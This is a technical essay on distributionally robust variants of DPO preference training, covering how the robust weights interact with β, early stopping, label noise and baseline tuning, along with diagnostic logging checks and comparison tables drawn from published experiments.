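*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested when group DRO helps. In the Waterbirds task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The CelebA task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of faces, with blond men as the rare group. In the MultiNLI task, BERT had to judge how two sentences relate, and could take a shortcut by treating words such as "never" as signs of contradiction. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

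| Task | Regularization | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on parameter size | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
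| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Once regularization prevented a perfect fit, group DRO was far better on the worst group, while its average accuracy was usually at most 3 points lower. A strong penalty on parameter size did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so early stopping is more promising for language models.

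Zhai and colleagues explain why the regularization has to be strong. They add a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters and prove that the penalized model stays close to the unpenalized one unless the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In the digit example, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions with a penalty of 10. They also note that methods of this kind did not significantly improve results in several real applications, even with early stopping.

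Going by the formulas, β does not supply the penalty in DPO, even though training starts from the reference model's parameters. No value of β gives a pair with a single label a finite best h. Conflicting labels or a label radius can make the best h finite, but the weights still have no effect if the model can reach every pair's optimum at once. In Jian and Yang's TPO, for example, the label radius sets the best margin, and the weight of a pair's group does not change it.

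A larger β can even make the weights irrelevant sooner. At h = 30, the loss on a pair is 0.55 with β = 0.01 and 0.05 with β = 0.1. Adam changes h at roughly the same speed in both runs, so the run with the larger β comes close to fitting its pairs much earlier. In an ordinary DPO run, early stopping is therefore more likely than β to be the regularization that keeps the weights relevant.

Xu and colleagues compared plain DPO after two, four and six passes through the data with KLDPO after two, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On an instruction-following benchmark, plain DPO scored 0.48 at every stopping point, and KLDPO scored 0.53 at τ = 0.1 and 0.56 at τ = 0.05. Scores on the other five benchmarks differed by at most 0.03 from those of plain DPO after two passes. The weights evidently changed the model at two passes. The comparison includes no KLDPO run of four or six passes, and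 β was 0.01 in every Llama run, so we cannot tell from it whether the advantage fades with training or depends on β.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, KLDPO was still more stable than plain DPO under a shift in preferences after 40 passes at β = 0.1. The learning rate was only 0.0000005, so the model may have been far from fitting every pair.

*DataFlex* (2026) cites work on other kinds of language-model training in which giving more weight to high-loss samples improved convergence and overall performance. That evidence may not transfer to DPO, because a model trained on a large body of ordinary text cannot predict every next word, so its losses never all approach zero.

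One could test this directly by training KLDPO and plain DPO for one, two, four and eight passes at two values of β, with τ/β held constant. If the regularization comes from early stopping, the gap between the methods should narrow as the number of passes grows, and do so sooner at the larger β.

### What to log

Four quantities show whether the robust weights have any effect. All four are computed from the weights that actually multiply the losses, collected from every GPU and scaled to sum to one over the batch. The first two are the effective sample size and the implied radius.

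The third measure is the correlation between each pair's loss and the logarithm of its weight. It should be exactly 1 for KLDPO and −1 for Dr. DPO, because the log-weight is a constant plus the loss divided by τ for KLDPO or by −β′ for Dr. DPO. If a GPU picks out the wrong weights for its own pairs after gathering the losses, the effective sample size and radius look normal, but the correlation is close to zero.

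The fourth is the angle between the weighted gradient and the plain gradient on the same batch. Very unequal weights can still barely change the update if the pairs all push the model in the same direction. The angle matters more than the length because Adam largely ignores the gradient's overall size. Random weights also tilt the gradient, so a useful baseline is the angle after shuffling the same weights among the pairs. If the real weights don't produce a larger angle than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that they emphasize anything in particular. Each angle requires extra gradient computations, but measuring it every few hundred steps is enough.

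The log below is an invented example of a KLDPO run with β = 0.1, τ = 1 and a batch size of 128. The effective sample sizes and radii follow from the spread of the losses under the formulas for normally distributed losses.

| Step | Mean loss | Standard deviation of losses | Effective sample size | Implied radius | Correlation | Angle | Angle, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 128 | 0 | undefined | 0° | 0° |
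| 200 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 117 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 8° | 7° |
| 800 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 21° | 12° |
| 6,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 127 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 2° | 2° |
| 800, one pair per GPU | 0.52 | 0.5 | 128 | 0 | undefined | 0° | 0° |
| 800, weights misassigned | 0.52 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 12° | 12° |

The weights are equal at the first step, as they should be. By step 200 they are unequal, but they change the gradient's direction little more than shuffled weights would. At step 800 the real weights have a clear effect. By step 6,000 the model has fitted nearly every pair, and the method has become plain DPO again. Lowering τ would make the weights unequal again, but they would have little effect with so little left to fit, so stopping earlier is the better remedy.

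The last two rows show coding errors. In the first of them, with one pair per GPU, the weights are equal even though the losses vary. The temperature cannot be the cause, because a temperature of 1 and a loss standard deviation of 0.5 should give an effective sample size of about 100. In the final row, the correlation shows that the weights are matched to the wrong pairs, and the angle is no larger than it is with shuffled weights.

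Worst-case accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for these checks because it adds nothing to ordinary preference accuracy. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst error rate over a KL ball ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except where the worst error rate reaches 100%.

Byrd and Lipton's comparison between seeds is more useful at the end of a run. A developer can train plain DPO with two random seeds and the robust version with one, then count how often each model agrees with each of the others on the order of held-out pairs. If the robust model agrees with a plain one as often as the two plain models agree with each other, the reweighting has changed the orderings no more than a new seed would.

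## Checking that the model is still learning

Robust settings that put nearly all the weight on a few pairs, or heavily penalize every confident prediction, may leave the model barely different from its reference model. This can be mistaken for successful robust training, because a model that has learned little also makes few confident mistakes. A badly chosen learning rate can have the same effect, so a developer needs to find the cause before changing any setting.

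### A few pairs carrying the batch

KLDPO divides each loss by τ to get the log-weight, so at τ = 0.025, losses with a standard deviation of 0.05 give log-weights with a standard deviation of 2. For 128 pairs, the large-batch formula gives an effective sample size of 128 · e^(−4), or about two pairs.

That figure is too low for a real batch because the formula accounts for extremely heavy pairs, which a batch of 128 seldom contains. Replacing the random draws with 128 evenly spread values from a normal distribution gives an effective sample size of about 12. The heaviest pair then has 22% of the weight, and the ten heaviest have two-thirds of it.

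An effective sample of 12 makes the gradient about as noisy as a plain batch of 12 pairs, so the noise is roughly three times as large as with equal weights. The noise averages out over many steps, but it still slows learning under Adam. Adam moves each parameter by the learning rate times a running average of the gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and noise inflates the divisor. Suppose that with equal weights, the noise in a parameter's gradient is three times the signal. The consistent part of each step is then about 0.32 of the learning rate. If the noise triples, the consistent part falls to about 0.1, and the model needs about three times as many steps to move the same distance.

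### When the heaviest pairs are wrong

Flipping the label on a pair with margin m raises its loss by m. KLDPO therefore gives a mislabelled pair exp(m/τ) times the weight of a correctly labelled pair on which the model is equally confident. Suppose 5% of the labels are flipped and the model has a margin of 0.2 in favour of the truly preferred response on every pair. The flipped pairs get 6% of the total weight at τ = 1, 28% at τ = 0.1 and 74% at τ = 0.05.

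In the last case, the flipped pairs push the margin back down. If the model can't tell them apart from the correctly labeled pairs, the formula for KLDPO's optimum gives a best margin of 0.14, compared with 2.94 for plain DPO on the same labels. At a low temperature, mislabeling 5% of the pairs can stop the model from learning.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) reported this sensitivity in ordinary classifiers. They trained a small network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend. One robust method minimized the average loss on the worst-performing fraction of examples, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), and another used a chi-squared ball. Both were less accurate than plain training. Their accuracy fluctuated during training while their losses fell smoothly, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence of stable learning.

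Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 examples that a plain model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, and the robust methods became accurate and stable. This may have removed hard but correct examples too, so their next test is better evidence about the effect of wrong labels. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data hardly affected plain training but badly hurt both robust methods.

Their remedy, also called DORO, drops the highest-loss fraction ε of each batch and applies the robust loss to the rest. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for plain training, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On a dataset of online comments, the same three methods reached 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. The best ε on CelebA was about 0.005, and a much larger one lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues chose their models using group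 labels in the validation data, and a developer without deployment data may not have such labels.

The same experiments suggest caution about large radii. In theory, the robust loss should focus on a fraction of the data as small as the smallest group, which was about 0.8% of CelebA, but the best fraction with DORO was 25%.

Later work has tried to treat bad training data and shifts after training as separate problems. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) proposes two checks for any method meant to handle both. Without a shift, the method should reduce to ordinary learning that resists outliers, and without outliers, it should reduce to ordinary robust optimization. KLDPO fails the first check because it becomes plain DPO as its radius goes to zero. Dr. DPO fails the second because it still favours easy pairs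 when the data is clean.

Li and colleagues also point out that DORO's algorithm has no error bound. Their method uses an estimate of the average gradient that resists corrupted examples, and its error grows with the square root of the share of corrupted examples. The guarantee covers convex losses on linear models, so it does not extend to fine-tuning a language model. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead build the ambiguity set from the loss functions, and report strong results on regression with outliers.

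Another option is to reverse the weights so that high-loss samples count less. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) does this by minimizing over the ambiguity set, using the heuristic that high-loss samples are more likely to be mislabelled. Dr. DPO also reweights in this direction and may fail to correct pairs that the model orders wrongly. If so, the margins would split into two clusters, one growing and the other stuck at or below zero.

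Implementers should check the sign in the exponent. In the appendix describing their Dr. DPO baseline, Kim and colleagues write the loss with a positive exponent, which is KLDPO's formula. Code written from it would give more weight to the pairs that Dr. DPO is supposed to down-weight.

### Objectives that keep the model near its reference

A label radius and a high β can keep the model close to the reference even when the gradients are well behaved. At β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's optimal h for a pair with an 80% preference is 1.4, compared with 13.9 for plain DPO at β = 0.1. Training longer does not help, because the model has already reached the objective's optimum, which is itself close to the reference.

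A Wasserstein radius can stop a whole model from learning, and not only its ambiguous pairs. Li and colleagues restate a known result for logistic regression: if an adversary can move the input features but not the labels, the worst-case loss is the plain loss plus ρ times the size of the parameter vector. The log-linear models that Xu and colleagues analyse turn DPO into logistic regression on the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The parameters of that regression are the trained model's parameters minus the reference model's. Applying the result gives

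robust loss = plain DPO loss + ρβ · ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where θ₀ is the reference model's parameter vector. The radius has become a second penalty on distance from the reference.

At the reference model, the gradient of the DPO loss has size β/2 times the length of the average feature difference, and the penalty resists movement with strength ρβ. The β cancels, so the model never moves if ρ is at least half that length. If the length is 0.1, for example, any radius of 0.05 or more keeps the model at its reference for any β. This derivation assumes a linear model and a Wasserstein distance of order one, so it doesn't give a usable threshold for WDPO on a language model. It does show that lowering β may not fix a radius that is too large.

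### A learning rate that looks like robustness

Under plain gradient descent, a developer can easily mistake the slower learning at a low β for an effect of the robust term. For example, a run at β = 0.1 might bring a typical pair to h = 10, where the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If the developer lowers β to 0.01 and keeps the learning rate and number of steps the same, the pair reaches only h = 1.4. Its margin is then 0.014 and its loss is 0.686, almost the starting value of log 2.

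Adam removes most but not all of this effect, because it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the gradient of h has a norm of 10 spread over a billion parameters, so a typical entry is about 0.0003. The constant then shrinks the step by less than 1% at β = 0.01, about 40% at β = 0.0001 and 98% at β = 0.000001. These illustrative figures fit Kruzhilov's finding that Adam runs stalled at β = 0.000001. Gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's size at each update, can also interfere, because a larger β pushes more batches over the cap.

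Even when Adam works as intended, the loss can be misleading. At h = 10, it is still 0.644 with β = 0.01 but 0.31 with β = 0.1.

### Four measurements and what they separate

The plain average loss is the right one to compare with the starting value of log 2, since the weighted loss can exceed log 2 while the model is improving. A plain loss that stays at log 2 usually means the model hasn't moved. A loss slightly below log 2 has several possible explanations, including a low β and contested labels. If 60% of the labels on a comparison favour one response, no model can achieve an average loss below 0.673 on it, so a loss of 0.68 may be close to a perfect fit.

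The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the model has moved without depending on β in this way. Estimating it requires sampling answers from the trained model, so the distribution of h on a fixed set of held-out pairs is a substitute that takes less compute. Checking h as well as the margin avoids mistaking a change in β for a change in the model.

The distribution also shows changes that an average hides. If a setting only shrinks every h toward zero, the share of pairs with a positive margin stays the same. If a robust method works on difficult pairs, some of their margins should change from negative to positive. A rise in the lowest margins that stops below zero is ambiguous, because shrinkage alone would cause it.

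The remaining measurement is quality on held-out data that resembles the training set. This requires comparing the model's generated answers with those of the reference model and plain DPO, as well as measuring the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* includes a check of this kind for on-policy reinforcement learning, with training and test problems drawn from the same set of school mathematics questions. The KL version scored 80.1% and the non-robust method 80.2%. The main experiments used a KL radius of only 0.01, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 98%, so the similar scores are weak evidence that larger radii would also preserve quality.

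The patterns in the table follow from the formulas, and a real run may mix several of them.

| Cause | KL from reference | h on held-out pairs | Plain training loss | Held-out answers | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low τ, a few pairs dominate | Low, or uneven between checkpoints | Bunched together, even on easy pairs | Higher than plain DPO's, and jumpy | Worse, and variable | Raise τ until the effective sample size recovers |
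| High β with a label radius | Low and steady | Small, near zero on ambiguous pairs | Flat | Close to the reference model's | Train longer; nothing changes |
| Low β with too small a learning rate | Near zero | Near zero on all pairs | Near log 2, falling slowly | Close to the reference model's | Raise the learning rate; h rises everywhere |
| Low β, trained too long | High | Large, though margins may be small | Well below log 2 | Often worse than the reference model's | Compare earlier checkpoints |

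If the cause is still unclear from the table, a developer can take the final checkpoint, switch off the robust term and train for a few hundred more steps at the same β. The learning rate should be the one used in the middle of the run, because schedules usually end near zero. If h rises quickly, the robust term was keeping it low. If h hardly moves, the optimizer or β is the more likely cause.

### Caution on ambiguous pairs only

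DPO-PRO penalizes confidence most on ambiguous pairs, but it also shrinks h considerably on clear ones. At ρ = 0.1, the best h is 52% of plain DPO's value for an 80% preference and 68% for a 95% preference. The ratio hardly improves for stronger preferences, and is only 65% for a 99.9% preference.

Smaller margins on clear pairs are therefore normal for DPO-PRO, so the developer should look at how margins vary with ambiguity instead. The developer can group held-out pairs by their soft labels, compute the average h in each group, and divide it by the average for plain DPO at the same β. If the caution is working as intended, the ratio is zero for contested pairs and rises to about two-thirds for clear ones. If β is too high or training ran for too few steps, the ratio would be roughly equal in all groups. Data with only one label per pair need some other measure of ambiguity first. For example,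 Kim and colleagues had a language model judge every pair ten times for a public health task.

In that task, the model wrote scoring rules that decide which mothers in a phone-based health programme in India should get a call from a health worker. When asked to favour young and elderly mothers, the plain DPO model also gave points for low income and low education. The DPO-PRO model gave no points for income. The instruction never mentioned income, so leaving it out is the sort of caution the method is meant to produce.

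On clean labels, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 did worse than plain DPO. On the health task with no added noise, it won 35.3% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 55.0%. On UltraFeedback, a reward model scored DPO-PRO's answers above the dataset's chosen answers 27.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for plain DPO. Reducing ρ to 0.008 raised DPO-PRO's figure to 32.6%, which suggests that 0.1 was too large for those labels.

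When Kim and colleagues added 30% label noise to the health data, the order reversed, and DPO-PRO scored 63.9% against 45.0% for plain DPO. DPO-PRO's score rose 29 points even though its labels had got worse. Caution cannot easily explain that rise, so random differences between runs or an unreliable judge may explain part of these gaps.

### When two penalties are justified

β and a radius both hold the model back, and using both may look like paying twice for the same protection. Theory from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, gives one case for paying both. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns from data collected in one environment and then acts in a slightly different one, as when a robot trained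 in simulation moves to a real workshop. The data may say little about some actions, and the new environment may respond differently even to familiar ones.

Their method first uses the data to construct a confidence region, a set of models of the training environment that probably contains the true one. Around each model in that region it places a robust set of perturbed environments. The score of a strategy is its expected return in the least favourable environment that can be reached this way:

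score(π) = minimum over models P in the confidence region, of the minimum over environments in the robust set around P, of the return of π.

The method then picks the strategy with the highest score. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the gap between this strategy and the best robust one is at most √C times the sum of the square roots of the estimation errors at each step of a task. C measures how well the data cover the situations that the best robust strategy would meet in every environment in the robust set. With enough data, the confidence region shrinks and the gap falls in proportion to 1/√n. The robust set around each model stays the same size, because more simulator data do not reduce the difference between the simulator and the workshop.

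The theorem shows that the two penalties together are enough, but not that a method with only one of them must fail. Their advantage is that the data only has to cover what the best robust strategy would do, while several earlier robust methods needed data covering every strategy.

In DPO, β corresponds loosely to the data penalty and ρ to the environment penalty. Blanchet and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and the environment's behaviour is uncertain, whereas DPO infers the rewards from preferences. Their confidence region shrinks as data accumulate, but β stays fixed. They also take the worst case over the return, while KLDPO takes it over the loss on preference pairs, so a low worst-case loss does not guarantee good answers in any particular deployment.

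Some DPO variants approximate the data penalty more closely than β does. Xu and colleagues describe χPO, which penalizes the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as a form of pessimism about the estimated reward. In theory, its β can shrink as the dataset grows. Ahmed and colleagues use a larger reward radius for responses with fewer comparisons. Combining either method with KLDPO's weights would be closer in structure to double pessimism than adding KLDPO to plain DPO, although neither paper trains this combination.

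Developers can check which error each setting covers. Suppose a dataset has few comparisons for the long, detailed answers that training tends to favour, and the developer also expects a larger share of medical questions after release. A higher β addresses the shortage of comparisons and a group radius addresses the change in questions, so both are justified. If the developer has instead raised β because the labels are noisy and added a label radius for the same noise, the model is constrained twice for one problem, and the first experiment should be to lower one of the two settings.

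## Comparing with plain DPO at its own best β

When a robust version of DPO beats plain DPO, the robust term may have helped, or the plain baseline may have had a poor β. Ruling out the second explanation requires tuning β for plain DPO as carefully as the robust setting. Most published comparisons use one β for every method and change only the robust setting.

| Method | β in the main comparisons | Plain DPO at other values of β? | Choice of robust setting |
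|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 0.1 for dialogue, 0.5 for summaries | Yes, in side experiments | Default β′ = 1, plus a separate sweep of β′ |
| KLDPO and WDPO | 0.1 for GPT-2, 0.01 for Llama | No | One or two values per Llama model |
| DPO-PRO | 0.25 | No | Three radii on one task, one on the other |
| TPO | 0.1 | No | A search over radii |

### When reweighting acts like a change in β

Tuning β matters more for pair reweighting than for most additions to DPO, because reweighting can have the same effect as a different β. When labels conflict, KLDPO's best h is the one plain DPO would reach at β(1 + 1/τ). The same calculation for Dr. DPO, with −β′ in place of τ, gives

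effective β = β(1 − 1/β′), for β′ above 1.

At β′ = 2, Dr. DPO has the same optimum as plain DPO at half the β. At the default β′ = 1, the effective β is zero, and a response that wins more than half of its comparisons has no finite best h. This formula relies on the same assumptions as the one for KLDPO, and no experiment has tested either formula.

A test of KLDPO therefore needs plain DPO runs at larger values of β, and a test of Dr. DPO needs runs at smaller ones. If plain DPO matches the robust method at one of those values, a developer can drop the robustness setting.

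### Dr. DPO on dialogue data

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, then trained it for one pass with each preference method at β = 0.1, with β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model's h is positive. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer.

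| Method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

On the original labels, Dr. DPO's win rate was 2.31 points above plain DPO's. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues raised plain DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.15, and its win rate rose to 55.40%. That change alone closes 45% of the gap, leaving Dr. DPO 1.27 points ahead. If GPT-4 judged 300 answers per model, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a lead that small could easily be chance. In the same appendix, a DPO variant with an α-divergence penalty and β = 0.000001 reached 58.45%, beating Dr. DPO without reweighting any pairs.

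The comparison isn't entirely fair to Dr. DPO either, because its win rate also comes from a single β and might rise with tuning. Plain DPO improved when β rose, whereas it should have improved when β fell if Dr. DPO won by acting like plain DPO with a smaller β. Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was also slightly lower than plain DPO's on the flipped data, which counts against that explanation too.

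Wu and colleagues varied β for both methods, with β′ held at 1. They measured preference accuracy on the dialogue data at several noise levels, and sentiment reward on film reviews with 0% and 40% of the labels flipped. They report that Dr. DPO improved on plain DPO at every β they tried. A method that is ahead at every β is also ahead at the other method's best β, so this sweep is the closest these papers come to a fair comparison. But it doesn't cover win rates, where retuning β closed nearly half of the gap.

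In a separate sweep of β′ at β = 0.1, the best β′ fell as the share of flipped labels rose. Each sweep varied one parameter and held the other fixed, so the two together can't show whether the best β′ changes with β. The weights depend on β/β′, which suggests that it does.

### The gain on flipped labels

With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's lead in win rate was 12.65 points, much larger than the gain from changing β on the original labels. This is the best evidence for Dr. DPO, but its win rate was also 5 points higher with flipped labels than with the original ones, although its accuracy fell by 7 points. Wrong labels should not make a model better, so the win rate must partly reflect something other than quality, perhaps the style or length of the answers, or chance.

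In a second evaluation, at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO again beat plain DPO by more on the flipped labels than on the original ones. Dr. DPO won 53.62% of comparisons after training on the original labels and 56.71% after training on the flipped ones. Plain DPO won 48.30% and 48.49%, so flipping 40% of the labels did not measurably hurt it. Dr. DPO's lead was 5.3 points on the original labels and 8.2 points on the flipped ones, compared with 2.3 and 12.7 in the main evaluation. Dr. DPO led in every case, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how the answers are produced and judged.

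On the summarization dataset TL;DR, Wu and colleagues compared Dr. DPO with plain DPO at β = 0.5 on the original labels. With answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, Dr. DPO's win rate was 71.29% and plain DPO's was 46.70%. Dr. DPO led by 6 to 25 points across five sampling temperatures. Such a gap on unaltered labels could mean that TL;DR has many wrong labels, or that β = 0.5 is a poor value for plain DPO. Huang and colleagues' plain DPO reached 55.8% on TL;DR at β = 0.05 with a smaller model, but against a different baseline. A sweep of β on this dataset would take little compute and would largely settle which explanation is right.

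Wu and colleagues also damaged the text instead of the labels, by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens. Dr. DPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than plain DPO's, a smaller gain than with flipped labels. This fits a method that detects pairs the model ranks in the opposite order from their labels.

### KLDPO on leaderboard benchmarks

Xu and colleagues trained three Llama models with β = 0.01 and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of six benchmarks. On the 8-billion-parameter model, instruction following (IFEval) rose from 0.62 with plain DPO to 0.75 with KLDPO at τ = 0.01, and competition mathematics (MATH) rose from 0.03 to 0.22. Multistep reasoning (MuSR) fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that fall came from two of the three MuSR tasks. Scores for tracking where objects are fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and scores for assigning people to teams fell from 0.35 to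 0.28.

The 8B model's mathematics score after plain DPO is suspiciously low. It is below the 0.08 that the 1B model scored after the same kind of training. Plain DPO at β = 0.01 probably damaged the 8B model, and KLDPO avoided the damage.

Jian and Yang also trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM and tested it on the same leaderboard. The table gives scores in percent.

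| Benchmark | Plain DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO at τ = 0.01, Xu and colleagues | Plain DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| Mixed hard tasks (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

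Jian and Yang's plain DPO is within 2.5 points of KLDPO on every benchmark, including the one where KLDPO did worse than Xu and colleagues' baseline. The two groups used different training data, and Jian and Yang trained for one pass and tuned their robust method at β = 0.1, ten times Xu and colleagues' value. Any of these differences could explain the better baseline. But ordinary DPO can evidently reach KLDPO's scores on this model, so the 13-point and 19-point gains don't measure what reweighting adds to a well-tuned baseline.

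The results are more mixed at 3 billion parameters. KLDPO at τ = 0.005 scored 74% on instruction following and 19% on mathematics, compared with 55% and 8% for Xu and colleagues' plain DPO and 61.5% and 21.4% for Jian and Yang's. Against Jian and Yang's stronger baseline, KLDPO still leads by about 12 points on instruction following but no longer leads on mathematics. The same caveats about data and training length apply.

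WDPO gained less than KLDPO. On the 3B model it scored 62% on instruction following and 6% on mathematics.

### The early-stopped baseline

Xu and colleagues did give plain DPO some extra tuning by comparing checkpoints after different numbers of passes. The number of passes made no difference to instruction following on the 1B model, but on the 8B model plain DPO scored 0.62 after two passes and 0.53 after four.

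The best result came after two passes, the earliest checkpoint in these comparisons, so the true best may have come earlier. An 8B model that loses 9 points between the second pass and the fourth may have peaked during the first. The training schedule is also uncertain. The main text describes two passes for KLDPO, but the appendix gives eight for the Llama runs, with a cosine learning-rate schedule. If a run stops after two of eight scheduled passes, its learning rate is still about 93% of the peak.

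Early stopping also can't replace a sweep of β. For contested labels, KLDPO at β = 0.01 has the same optimum as plain DPO at these values:

| τ | Effective β |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 2.01 |

Preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM seldom conflict, so the formula is useful for choosing which baselines to try but not for predicting their scores. Even so, the baseline's β was 11 to 200 times smaller than these values. A few plain DPO runs with β between 0.1 and 2 would have tested whether KLDPO's weights do anything that a stronger KL penalty cannot. Xu and colleagues also don't report the reference models' leaderboard scores or the trained models' KL divergence. Without these, a reader can't tell whether KLDPO improved the model or only preserved what it could already do.

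The same question arises in the experiments that deliberately shift preferences. In the emotion task, plain DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training mixture of fear and anger, and KLDPO and WDPO did better as the mixture moved away from it. Raising β in plain DPO would produce a similar trade-off, because a model that has moved less toward fear loses less when the preference shifts toward anger.

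In another task, Xu and colleagues trained the 1B model on pairs of reward objectives and scored it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO and WDPO beat plain DPO on all five, including overall reward. Caution alone probably wouldn't raise every score, so this is better evidence that the robust terms helped. But all the models trained for four passes at β = 0.01, so the baseline had neither early stopping nor a retuned β.

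### What the label radii added

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback with β = 0.25, comparing plain DPO with DPO-PRO at three radii. The table shows how often a reward model, and separately GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Reward model, no flips | Reward model, 30% flipped | Reward model, 60% flipped | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | GPT-4o-mini, 30% flipped | GPT-4o-mini, 60% flipped |
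|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level when a reward model does the scoring. But in their results, plain DPO scores higher at 30% flips than DPO-PRO does at any of the three radii. GPT-4o-mini preferred plain DPO at both 0% and 30% flips.

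DPO-PRO beats plain DPO under both judges only at 60% flips, perhaps because it stayed closer to the reference model. A larger β would also keep plain DPO closer to the reference model, so the relevant baselines at 60% flips are plain DPO with a β well above 0.25 and the reference model with no preference training. The comparison includes neither. The best radius also changes with the noise level, from 0.008 without flips to 0.1 with 60% flips, so a developer who doesn't know the noise level can't pick the best radius for it.

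TPO's label radius had a smaller effect. On the leaderboard, Jian and Yang kept TPO's other two forms of protection and varied only the label radius. Their scores for instruction following, in percent, were:

| Model | Plain DPO | TPO, no label radius | TPO, smaller label radius | TPO, larger label radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 50.8 | 53.0 (ρ = 0.01) | 53.1 (ρ = 0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5 | 63.5 | 63.6 (ρ = 0.01) | 65.6 (ρ = 0.05) |
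| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 79.6 (ρ = 0.005) | 77.5 (ρ = 0.01) |

On the 8B model, the gain from the label radius appears at 0.005 and disappears at 0.01. A label radius of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from the factor σ(−m) that scales each update. The factor falls from 0.50 to 0.49 at a margin of zero, and from 0.12 to 0.11 at a margin of 2. Changes this small over one pass through the data should barely affect the model, so differences of 2 points between radii may well be variation between runs. Scores on the other five benchmarks mostly moved by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

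Jian and Yang's test with simulated shifts separates the three kinds of protection more clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on emotion data, then changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and changed the preferences, all at once. Preference accuracy was 82.6% for plain DPO, 82.1% with only the group radius, 83.2% with only the label radius, 84.4% with only the prompt radius and 85.3% with all three. Perturbing the prompt embeddings alone gave about two-thirds of the full gain, and the group radius alone did not help. The search ranges for TPO cover hundreds of combinations of settings, while plain DPO was run with one β.

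### The same method in different hands

Comparisons by other groups are a useful check because those groups have no reason to favour the method. Of these methods, only Dr. DPO appears in three of the papers.

| Experiment | Measure | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, dialogue, original labels | Win rate | 54.4% | 56.7% |
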